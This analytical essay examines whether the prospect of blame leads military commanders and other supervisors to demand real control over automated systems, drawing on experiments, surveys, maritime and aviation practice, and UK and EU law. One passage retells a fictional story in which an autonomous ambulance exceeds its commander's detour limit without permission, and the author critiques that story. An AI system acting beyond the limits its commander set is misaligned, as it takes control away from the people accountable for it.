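The model leaves out the officer's conscience. Suppose guilt over an unstopped error would add 20 to his losses, whether or not anybody blamed him. The values in the first case would become 1.5 for nominal control and 2.0 for real control, so he would demand real control without any increase in blame. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an officer who insists on control may be trying to avoid killing the wrong people rather than to avoid blame.

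The argument also assumes that intervening can only prevent errors, not cause them, but people can override a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues classify the Vincennes as such a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement. A serving officer often cannot decline a post without resigning or damaging his career.

### Accountability in the laboratory

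The most direct evidence comes from psychologists who studied automation bias in students and airline pilots in the 1990s. One of them, Linda Skitka, first measured the size of the problem. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through simulated flights, watching gauges and a map while keeping a moving target centred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

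The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 among students who had to watch for themselves. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, five more than the other group.

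Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether holding people accountable would reduce errors from automation bias. It did when participants were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this study as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but adds that there is surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with automation.

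In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, and the result was less encouraging. Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference to it. However, pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they went back through their data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. The link may also exist because careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

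The same four researchers had also presented accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which covered two groups of participants. Some of its data may also appear in their other papers, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

Accountability helped students but not pilots, possibly because pilots already answer for their aircraft by law and by habit, so a researcher's instruction added little. If so, commanders may respond more like the pilots, since they already answer for their units.

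These experiments concern accountability, which is closer to blame than anything else in this section, but having to explain oneself to a psychologist is far milder than losing a command. The participants also had reliable instruments, so checking the automation took little effort and was effective, as in the second case of the model. The experiments show that accountable people may make better use of control they already have, but the argument about commanders requires that they also demand control they lack. A Patriot crew with no wider picture of the air traffic could not have obtained one by feeling more accountable.

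The prospect of blame may also have less effect if automation makes people feel less responsible. Cummings, writing particularly about military systems, warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems could weaken a user's sense of moral agency. An officer who thinks of a strike as the computer's decision may not expect to be blamed, however likely that is.

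### Troops who wanted a pilot overhead

Soldiers on the ground once expressed a strong preference for human pilots, which looks at first like a demand for control. Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 American troops, asking whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations. Some of the troops were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes, and others were joint fires observers, who help them find targets.

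Macdonald and Schneider found that almost 90% of the troops in their study preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. They concluded that these troops wanted pilots with "skin in the game". *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes this finding and criticises their article.

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, a later reply to critics, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They suggested that confidence might have to reach a certain level before it produced trust, but could not find that level in their data.

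Experience with drones made little difference to respondents' support for them. On average, respondents had used drones for 20% of the strikes they had directed. Those above the average were slightly more supportive of drones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.308). Support was roughly twice as high among those who had more contact with drone crews, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.115).

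The troops seem to have wanted the pilot to share their danger. They were not concerned with who would get the blame. Choosing the crewed aircraft would not obviously have given the controller more power over the strike either, because he was talking to a human pilot in both cases, and the drone's pilot was simply somewhere else. Wanting somebody else to have something at stake is quite different from an officer wanting control because his own career is at stake.

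The preference itself is also open to doubt. Anderson and colleagues, several of whom flew drones, pointed out that the observers were not qualified to direct strikes and that roughly half of Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider used a snowball sample, in which participants help recruit others, so their participants may not represent controllers in general.

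Anderson and colleagues also looked at what troops did. In the battle for Sirte, in Libya, more than 70% of the strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly troops at risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. This is good evidence that troops were willing to rely on drones in the situation that had worried the survey's respondents, but weaker evidence that they preferred drones, since a soldier under fire may take whatever is available. The critics also had their own reasons to defend drone crews.

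Effectiveness could explain much of the disagreement. A reply published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) described the "soda straw" problem, in which a drone's pilot sees a small area in great detail but not the wider area around it. Anderson and colleagues argued that fighters were better for destroying a building and Reapers for hitting one person in an alley, because the Reaper's missiles were smaller. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard suggested in War on the Rocks that respondents might have had little experience of drones. A controller could hold any of these views without thinking about blame.

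Macdonald and Schneider raised a question closer to this one, whether troops would trust drones more if they could control them from the battlefield, but left it for future research. Anderson and colleagues replied that ground troops had been flying small surveillance drones for more than a decade. However, it is much easier to answer for a surveillance flight than for a missile strike.

### What makes officers trust AI

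In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College put the question to more senior people by surveying officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will choose their future generals and admirals (*Trust but Verify*, Modern War Institute). The full study, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), was a conjoint experiment, in which each person judges several imaginary systems that differ in many ways at once and the researcher works out how much each feature affects the answers.

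The systems were meant for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. Officers trusted them more when they had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The officers also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

Lushenko's experiment is the best evidence that senior officers value human control over AI, but it does not show why they do. He defined trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, so his study is about perceived performance. Drawing on earlier research, he wrote that leaders blamed for a failed war fought on a machine's advice could face anything from censure to removal, but he did not vary the likelihood of blame in the experiment.

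The survey's finding about oversight has two possible explanations. Officers may think that a system under international supervision is safer. They may also think that they will not be blamed alone for failures if an outside body has approved the system. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but the difference matters because an officer with the second motive might be content with a certificate that protects him from blame without giving him any control.

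Younger soldiers seem to have similar preferences. In an earlier study by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed machines than in one where machines directed humans. This is unsurprising, and taking orders from a machine is unappealing for many reasons besides blame.

Kahn and colleagues tested cadets' behaviour instead of their opinions. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the experiment. Each tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

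Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education and exposure to AI may explain this, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, so they have a reason to learn when to doubt them. But the only reward for taking part was a bonus worth 0.1% of the available points in a course, and the cadets were not accountable for a real strike. The study therefore provides some evidence about judgement but little about the effect of blame.

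People who will never face a military inquiry also dislike machines killing on their own. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that, in every country, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of six military uses of AI. If civilians with no military career at stake want a human in charge, an officer's similar preference is poor evidence that he fears for his career.

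Senior officers' public statements are usually too general to show whether the prospect of blame makes commanders demand real control. Robert Ashley, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, has said that "[t]rust remains essential", especially when decisions have to be quick. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who led the air campaign against Islamic State, called Predator and Reaper drones "instrumental" to its defeat, which is a judgement about results. Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) is more relevant and warns that "Autonomy absent accountability erodes trust". None of these statements specifies what tests a commander should see, what limits to set or when to refuse to launch.

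### A more direct test

An experiment could test the argument more directly by presenting officers with the same drone swarm and varying two facts. Some would read that a previous commander had lost his post after the drones hit the wrong target, and others that an inquiry had cleared him. Separately, some would learn that a package of trials and limits would let them stop 60% of serious errors, and others only 20%. Each officer would then choose whether to use the swarm as it was, insist on the package and accept a delay, or ask not to use the swarm.

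If the model is roughly right, the dismissal should make officers hold out for the package mainly when it stops 60% of errors. If the dismissal makes no difference in either group, blame is probably not what drives them. If it makes them hold out just as often for the useless package, that would suggest they want to look careful more than they want to be in control.

Even this would measure only what officers say they would do. Records of real requests for tests, limits and delays would be better evidence, especially if researchers could compare requests made before and after a well-publicised dismissal. The comparison would have to account for the accident that led to the dismissal, because the accident also gives everyone a reason to worry about safety.

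### From human control to human command

Some researchers think commanders should want something other than control. For over a decade, diplomats and campaigners have discussed autonomous weapons in terms of "meaningful human control". There is no agreed definition, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that definitions tend to share:

- The operator has enough training and information to make an informed decision.
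- There is a way to intervene, and enough time to use it.
- Designers have tested the system well enough for its behaviour to be predictable and reliable.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

An officer worried about blame would presumably want the first three very much. Hepworth and colleagues, researchers in Australia, think the second is too demanding for autonomous systems in war. A machine that depends on constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. Supervision also slows the machine down, and speed may be the reason for using it. They consider it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them so much that they have little autonomy.

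In April 2026 they proposed "meaningful human command" instead. The idea comes from mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies share, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept, then lets them decide how to do it. The machine would be one of the subordinates. The commander would exercise power mostly beforehand, by choosing a system that others have tested and certified, setting its limits and specifying when it must report back.

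They illustrate this with a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly concealed one. He orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round it would add 7%. The vehicle tries to message him but has no signal, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this when he eventually hears about it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

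Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a success because the vehicle acted on what the commander wanted when it could not contact him. But if the soldier had died on the way, the commander's name would still have been on the order, even though the vehicle had exceeded the limit he set without his permission. He would have had a good deal of control over the plan but none over the decision to exceed that limit.

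Carrying on may well be the right default for an ambulance, since stopping in the woods could kill the patient. But under the American directive, a weapon that reached its limits would have to stop or request more input, so if it had lost contact, it would have to stop. Hepworth and colleagues intend their idea to cover all military AI, so a commander would need to know which limits a machine may reinterpret and which it must follow.

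Their answer to the problem of blame is also incomplete. They argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system, and they want to hold the whole military unit accountable. But such a chain does not show that anyone in it had enough control to deserve the blame. Commanders can also lose their careers, a penalty that cannot be applied to a unit.

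The proposal still has a practical advantage for the officer with the drone swarm. He cannot supervise the drones once they are out of radio range, so demanding the power to intervene would amount to refusing the weapon. Tests and limits are the only control left to him. If they could stop many errors with less effort than constant supervision, the threat of blame should make him ask for them. However, Hepworth and colleagues offer a concept and a story, with no interviews or experiments involving commanders, so it is unknown whether officers would accept blame on those terms.

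## Does the prospect of blame make people avoid supervising automation?

An officer who cannot get real control over an automated system can still try to escape the blame for it. In the model above, he declines the post when blame is likely and the control on offer is weak, but declining is only one way out. The officer with the drone swarm has at least four:

- He can refuse the post, by turning down the brigade or retiring.
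- He can take the post but refuse to use the system, for example by calling for artillery instead.
- He can pass the approval to someone else, either up to his general or down to a lieutenant.
- He can stay in the post and approve whatever the system recommends without checking it.

Civilians can often do any of these, but an officer has less choice. Turning down an assignment can end his career, as it could for the colonel who must sign for the drones to get his brigade, and refusing a lawful order to use a weapon is an offence. But asking a superior to approve a strike and delegating a task to a subordinate are both ordinary staff work. An officer can also approve a recommendation unread without anyone's permission, and his signature will look the same as if he had checked it carefully.

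These quieter kinds of avoidance can also do more harm, and a service that counted only resignations would miss them. When nobody will take a post, the service at least knows that it is empty, but if the officer signs without checking, his superiors think they have a supervisor when they don't. If he passes the approval on instead, it may go up to someone with more authority but probably less time and less knowledge of the target, or down to someone who may find it harder to say no.

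### Reluctance to decide for others

Many people would rather not decide for others, even when nobody will blame them. Micah Edelson and colleagues showed this in *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions* (2018). Volunteers faced uncertain gambles and could decide alone or defer to a majority vote of their group. They deferred more often when the result affected everyone's winnings than when it affected only their own, the public radio station WKMS reported. The University of Zurich attributed this to a change in how much certainty people need before deciding, rather than in their general taste for being in charge.

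Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, used a task without gambling. Participants judged which of two circles contained more dots, and a correct answer earned 15 points, either for the participant alone or for each of four group members. People were equally accurate in both cases but less confident when the group's points depended on their answer. This difference in confidence remained in a separate sample of 108 people who were told after each answer whether it was right. Raising a person's own prize from 15 to 60 points did not lower confidence, so the size of the stake probably did not cause the difference.

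In another version, participants could hand the choice to a panel of experts, knowing whether the panel was right 70% or 90% of the time. They delegated more often when deciding for the group, but only if the panel was right 90% of the time. The increase was less than a tenth of the effect of the panel's accuracy.

An officer deciding for other people may therefore doubt himself more than his ability warrants. If he believes the machine is accurate, that doubt would push him to accept its advice rather than refuse to use it. This would be likely in a Patriot crew that had learned to trust its screens.

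Nobody in these experiments faced punishment, though, and the most they could lose was points or a little money. Commanders may also be less reluctant than most people to make decisions that affect others. In the 2018 study, the players whose behaviour changed least when others were affected tended to be leaders in real life, and armed forces choose commanders partly for their willingness to decide.

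### Passing the decision on

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, added punishment. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also pass the decision to the second player, who then had to choose between the same two options. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the rest of the group.

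In a separate version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. The table shows the average punishment after an unfair split.

| Who made the unfair choice | Points the first player lost | Points the second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

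Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by more than two-thirds, while delegating to the die reduced it by about a third from the 4.64 points that first players in that version lost when they made the unfair choice themselves.

The prospect of punishment also made the first players more likely to delegate to the second player. When punishment was possible, 56% delegated, compared with 17% when it was not. Other students played the game ten times, and their delegation rate rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. First players had good reason to delegate, because in the single-round game it earned them an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

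This is the clearest evidence that fear of punishment can make people hand a decision to someone else, although each group had only about 35 first players and a point was worth only three Swiss francs. An autonomous weapon falls between the second player and the die, because it selects a target but nobody can punish it. If people treat it like the die, a commander who leaves the decision to the weapon keeps most of the blame, and would be better protected by having a lieutenant approve the target.

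Like the second player, the lieutenant cannot refuse. But the second player had real control over the split, and a lieutenant with 18 seconds to check each target might lack real control, so the experiment cannot show whether people would blame him as heavily. Delegation would also protect a real commander less than it protected the students, because the Army holds commanders responsible for everything their units do.

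Decision-makers may not escape much blame by having someone else announce the decision. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting Blame?*, found that people punished both the person who made an unfair decision and the spokesperson who delivered it. Sharing the decision may work better. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* cites research suggesting that members of a group can shift blame onto each other, and that people find groups harder to punish than individuals. It gives the example of the intelligence agencies that defended their reports on Iraqi weapons by saying that everyone had agreed. A commander who gets five officers to approve a strike may feel safer from blame even if none of them has checked the target.

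### Ships' masters

Ships' masters have long been held responsible for things they only partly control. In 2018, French prosecutors charged the American master of the cruise ship Azura because its fuel contained 1.68% sulphur, above a European limit of 1.5%. The ship's owner, Carnival, said he had used the fuel in good faith and on the company's instructions, while the prosecutors said he knew it was illegal. They asked for a €100,000 fine, of which Carnival would pay €80,000, according to Nautilus Federation's *Fair Treatment for Seafarers* (2019).

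Nautilus International's *Nine in ten seafarers fear criminalisation, hears Nautilus General Meeting* (2019) reported a survey of 612 seafarers by a federation of maritime unions. It found that 87% worried about criminalisation, meaning criminal charges after an accident or other incident on board, and 70% said the fear had harmed their feelings about working at sea. Unions have an interest in showing that their members need protection, and worried members may be more likely to answer. The federation says that prosecutions are relatively few.

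A larger survey by a legal research centre suggests that masters have more reason to worry than their crews. *Justice for Seafarers?* (2012), by Seafarers' Rights International, found that 8% of 3,480 seafarers had faced criminal charges, compared with almost 24% of masters. Of those whose charges concerned their professional duties, 87% said they had no lawyer.

It is less clear that fear makes people leave. Linington (2018), in *Is the criminalisation of shipmasters following incidents now an occupational hazard?*, reported from a union symposium that arrests were starting to deter seafarers from rising through the ranks. But the survey presented there measured how people felt about the job and did not count resignations or refused promotions. It also reached union members rather than people who had already left, so it could easily miss anyone fear had driven out.

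Three-quarters of the union respondents asked for more information about their legal rights and responsibilities. The unions offer a 24-hour helpline, lawyers and cover for members' professional certificates, and they want professional tribunals instead of criminal courts to judge masters. The shipowners' association BIMCO (2026) has started a campaign that also objects to "unjust criminalisation". These measures would make the job less risky for masters, but would not give them any more control over the fuel their companies buy.

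Morale can also improve while the fear persists. Seafarers' happiness rose from 7.05 to 7.26 out of 10 in a quarterly survey at the end of 2025, even though respondents feared becoming unwittingly involved in crimes they could not see or control, according to maritimes.gr's *Seafarer Happiness Index shows modest recovery at end of volatile year*.

In the 2012 survey, 46% of those who answered the question said they would be reluctant to cooperate fully with an inquiry after an accident. One explained that "the information that I would provide might be used against me". People can therefore stay in a post that exposes them to blame and protect themselves by saying less, which makes it harder for investigators to find out what went wrong.

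A ship's master can leave more freely than a military commander and probably has more to fear from criminal courts, especially foreign ones. If many masters stay anyway, commanders seem unlikely to refuse en masse to supervise automated weapons. Commanders could more easily come to share masters' reluctance to talk, because an officer who supervises an automated weapon may be the only person who knows whether he really checked its recommendation.

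### Security chiefs and clinicians

Chief information security officers, who run companies' defences against hackers, also answer for failures they can only partly prevent. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony after hackers stole customers' data in 2016. He received three years of probation. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, after a major Russian hack. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest in November 2025.

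Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, and the regulator accused Brown of misleading investors about the company's security. Both men had far more control over their own statements than over the hackers who attacked their companies, so the cases are poor examples of moral crumple zones.

They may still frighten other security chiefs, some of whom have asked to be covered by the insurance that pays directors' legal costs. Much of the polling on whether security chiefs want to leave comes from companies that sell security products, so I would give it little weight. A security chief can also change jobs, or negotiate his insurance before accepting one, while a commander cannot insure himself against losing his command.

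A profession can make responsibility easier to accept, as the example of clinicians shows. According to Linington, Natalie Beswetherick of the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy told the maritime symposium that British medical practitioners very rarely face criminal prosecution. A regulator usually decides whether a physiotherapist is fit to practise, and the society provides malpractice cover for its 57,000 members.

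A British clinician who signs off an AI system's advice therefore has less to fear from the criminal courts than a ship's master, though a complaint could still end her career. She can often examine the patient or the scan herself, so she has more real control than a commander has over a distant target. For her, the greater danger may be approving the advice too readily, especially if relying on the software has weakened her skills, as the endoscopy research suggests it can. None of this shows whether clinicians turn down AI tools because they fear blame.

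### Ambulance crews

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about responsibility. The staff, who might have to work with such a system, imagined an ambulance that drove itself without the crew needing to touch the wheel or pedals.

When asked who would be mainly responsible for a crash, 21 of the 34 people (62%) chose the onboard crew for ordinary driving, and 19 (56%) chose the crew for emergency runs. Eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer for ordinary driving, and nine did so for emergency runs. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average. They would apparently hold a crew mostly responsible even though the system was driving and the crew might have been treating a patient.

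One respondent wrote that they would refuse to switch on the automated driving if drivers might be held responsible for crashes that happened while it was in control. This is only one person's view, but written comments were optional, so others may have felt the same without saying so.

Respondents were much less willing to ride in the ambulance on emergency runs, but their other answers suggest that blame was not the main worry. Of the 34 respondents, 30 named the same responsible party for both kinds of driving. Several mentioned doubts about how the system would cope with emergency traffic, and these doubts probably explain more of the drop in willingness.

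Fire crews, like soldiers, have ranks, urgent work and a duty to turn up. Many of these respondents seem to have seen responsibility for the vehicle as part of the job, and commanders may see their own responsibility the same way. But the questionnaire did not describe a particular crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened, so respondents may have imagined more control than they would really have.

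### Officers who decline command

Lieutenant colonels in the US Army can choose whether to compete for command of a battalion. In 2024, 54% of those eligible opted out of the assessment for these posts, up from an average of 40% since 2019, according to Military.com's *More than Half of Senior Army Officers Are Turning Down Command Consideration* (2024). Officers can instead take staff jobs with the same pay and less pressure.

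The Army gave reasons other than fear of blame for the opt-outs. A spokesperson said that most of those who opted out did so because of personal and family circumstances, such as being eligible to retire or wanting to keep their families settled. Internal Army reports also mention work-life balance and scheduling conflicts. The article says the cause of the recent increase is unclear, and it does not mention automation. Some officers may give the Army a family reason when they have another one, but the figures provide no evidence of that. The Army has since dropped the programme and returned to its older selection boards, according to the news aggregator Particle News, so later figures may be hard to compare.

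Junior officers have complained about something closer to nominal control. *The Army doesn't know why junior officers are leaving* (Army Times, 2023) describes a survey, conducted by the article's writer, in which they most often cited a lack of autonomy or control as a reason for leaving. The survey suggests that too little control can drive officers out even without fear of blame. However, their comments tied the problem to poor leadership, and they wanted more freedom from their superiors rather than more power over a machine.

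Better evidence would come from comparing similar posts with and without an automated system to supervise, before and after a well-publicised punishment. If officers started avoiding only the posts that involved supervising automation, fear of blame would be a plausible explanation. A service could test whether those who stayed were still checking the system's recommendations by planting known errors during exercises and counting how many they approved.

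### Could the post disappear?

If every supervisor risks being blamed for the system's failures, an institution might abolish the supervisor's post and let the system run unsupervised. This is conjecture, because none of the surveys, experiments or accidents described so far shows an institution doing so to avoid the problem of blame.

Institutions have other reasons to remove supervisors. Uber put more cars on the road by dropping the second operator, and Hepworth and colleagues want military machines to need less supervision because an enemy can jam the radio link. A shortage of willing supervisors could strengthen the case for removing them, but its influence on the decision would be hard to determine.

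Senior officers also have a selfish reason to keep the supervisor's post. Without a supervisor, whoever approved the system is the nearest human to blame. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the first player escaped far more punishment by delegating the decision to a person than by delegating it to a die. A general who abolished the lieutenant's post would be like the player who delegated to the die. He might prefer to keep a lieutenant at the console, even one who could do almost nothing there, and he can order someone to take the post.

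## What rules would match blame to control?

Lawmakers can match blame to control more closely by shielding people who lack control from blame, as the UK has tried to do for self-driving cars. They can also make employers give supervisors more control, as the EU has for some uses of artificial intelligence. Neither set of rules covers weapons.

### The British user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge". This is a person who sits where he could take control of a car while a government-authorised self-driving feature is driving it. During that time he commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it runs a red light or hits a cyclist.

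To qualify for authorisation, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings, ready to step in immediately. Tesla's Autopilot and the Uber test car would fail this test because both relied on a driver to supervise them, so McGee, Aziz Riad and Vasquez would have had no immunity. The Act removes the supervisor's job in authorised cars but leaves people who supervise other cars as exposed to blame as before.

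The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform. In *The Law Commission publishes AV report*, the barrister Lucy McCormick (2022) summarises their case for a clear line at which the user stops being responsible for driving. SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* reports that the commissions expected some cars to become able to drive themselves for part of a journey "without a human paying attention to the road". With a clear line, courts don't have to decide after each crash how closely someone should have been watching a car that usually needed no help.

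The user-in-charge still has duties. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that he must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. He may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when he needs to take over driving, but he may not use a mobile phone.

When the car needs him to take over, it issues a "transition demand", which gives him a set period to do so. Suppose the period is ten seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally throughout, and if it runs a red light in the seventh second, he is still immune. After the tenth second, he is responsible for the driving even if he has not touched the wheel. However, the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and he keeps his immunity for any offence that results from its failure to do so.

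The Act also deals with bad handoffs. The Uber system sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. If an authorised car handed back control that late, its user would be guilty only if their driving then fell below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances, and this contributed to the offence.

He remains liable for unpaid tolls and for where he leaves the car parked. He also loses his immunity if he tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside the places and conditions the government has authorised, or knows that someone else has done so.

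In court, he has to prove that he was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The car's records will usually be the best evidence of both, and the company may hold them. The Act lets the government make companies collect and share such data, but the detailed rules are still to come. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says access to this data will probably be one of the most significant issues for insurers.

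### The company that answers instead

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other body with general responsibility for keeping the car fit to drive itself. The regulator can fine the entity, order it to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. A single traffic infraction is enough to justify a suspension.

However, the company is not liable for the offence that a human driver would have committed. If an authorised car kills someone even though the company was careful and honest, there may be nobody to convict. The victim's family would still receive money, because the insurer pays without anyone having to prove fault, according to the Scottish Law Commission's summary of the review.

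The heaviest criminal penalties are for misleading the regulator. Giving it false safety information, or failing to provide information it requires, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the truth would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. These offences target the kind of deception Boeing admitted in the 737 MAX case.

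The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* could also create a small crumple zone inside the company. The government may require each company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, that individual is guilty too, unless he proves that he took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A senior manager is guilty only if he consented to the offence or connived in it. If engineers withheld information from the nominated individual, he would therefore have to prove his own diligence, while prosecutors would have to prove that a senior manager consented or connived. However, a company can nominate someone only with his consent.

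### Still waiting for the first authorised car

Nobody has the immunity yet. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which ministers plan to put before it in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government aims to implement the Act the same year, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. That timetable looks tight, since techUK expected consultation on the rest of the framework only around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

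Some parts of the Act are further ahead. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records that the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), marketing a car as "self-driving" or "autonomous" without authorisation will be an offence from 7 January 2027, punishable by up to two years in prison. The marketing ban may help today's drivers sooner than the immunity does, because overselling a system encourages the kind of trust that led McGee to expect Autopilot to avoid the collision.

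### Europe's oversight duties

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act keeps human supervisors for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and regulates the conditions of their job. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that supervisors can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

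These provisions come close to requiring real control, but neither article limits how many decisions one person may check in a given time. An employer could give a well-trained clerk a stop button and 200 job applications an hour, far too many to check properly. A regulator could argue that this is not effective oversight, but would have to win that argument case by case.

The duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not help military commanders.

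It is doubtful that such duties do more than name a responsible person. Faas and colleagues note that a screen offering only "approve" or "ignore" might meet the EU's requirements, although they think oversight based on pseudo-choices should not. Participants in their drone experiment could always reject every action on offer, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. This is unsurprising, since doing nothing could not save the drone, and a right to refuse has little value when refusing does not prevent the crash.

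The same experiment raises a harder problem with giving supervisors meaningful choices. Participants chose more accurately only when the AI left them a single option, because that option was always correct. Where a machine is that reliable, a supervisor with more freedom may make it less safe, and Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require one. A regulator could settle this for a particular system by planting errors and measuring how many the supervisors catch. Supervisors who catch almost none provide very little oversight, but their employer can still blame them when the system fails.

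In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review written for a Dutch drone-swarm project, the philosopher Anthony Longo (2026) describes how principles become audit trails and checklists. He thinks regulators should ask whether these support human judgement or "merely demonstrate control on paper". Control that exists only on paper can be worse for supervisors than none. A training certificate and a stop button make it look as if they could have prevented the failure, and the EU's AI Act gives them no immunity if they could not.

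### Just culture in aviation

Aviation has long faced the related problem that people hide their mistakes when they fear punishment. Its answer is "just culture", under which staff are punished for gross negligence or deliberate violations, but not for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience.

In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own errors to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. European rules limit when employers can punish staff for what they report, but leave national criminal law in place. A pilot can therefore report a near miss fairly safely, but has much less protection once people have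 died.

Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people from punishment encourages them to report. In 2001 it introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for aviation. Its air traffic control company, Naviair, said it received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But the new law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be credited to protection alone. More reports also do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Air France received many reports from its crews before Flight 447 but responded to them poorly.

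The UK plans something similar for self-driving cars, with inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The Act also limits prosecutors' use of statements that the regulator compels people at these companies to make, except in cases about safety information or obstruction. This gives some protection to an engineer who explains a fault, and might reduce the kind of reluctance to cooperate that ships' masters and crews described.

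### What armed forces could adopt

American military services already separate safety investigations from disciplinary ones and can promise witnesses confidentiality. This helps investigators learn what happened, but only after an accident. Other measures could give supervisors more control beforehand, or at least show how little they had.

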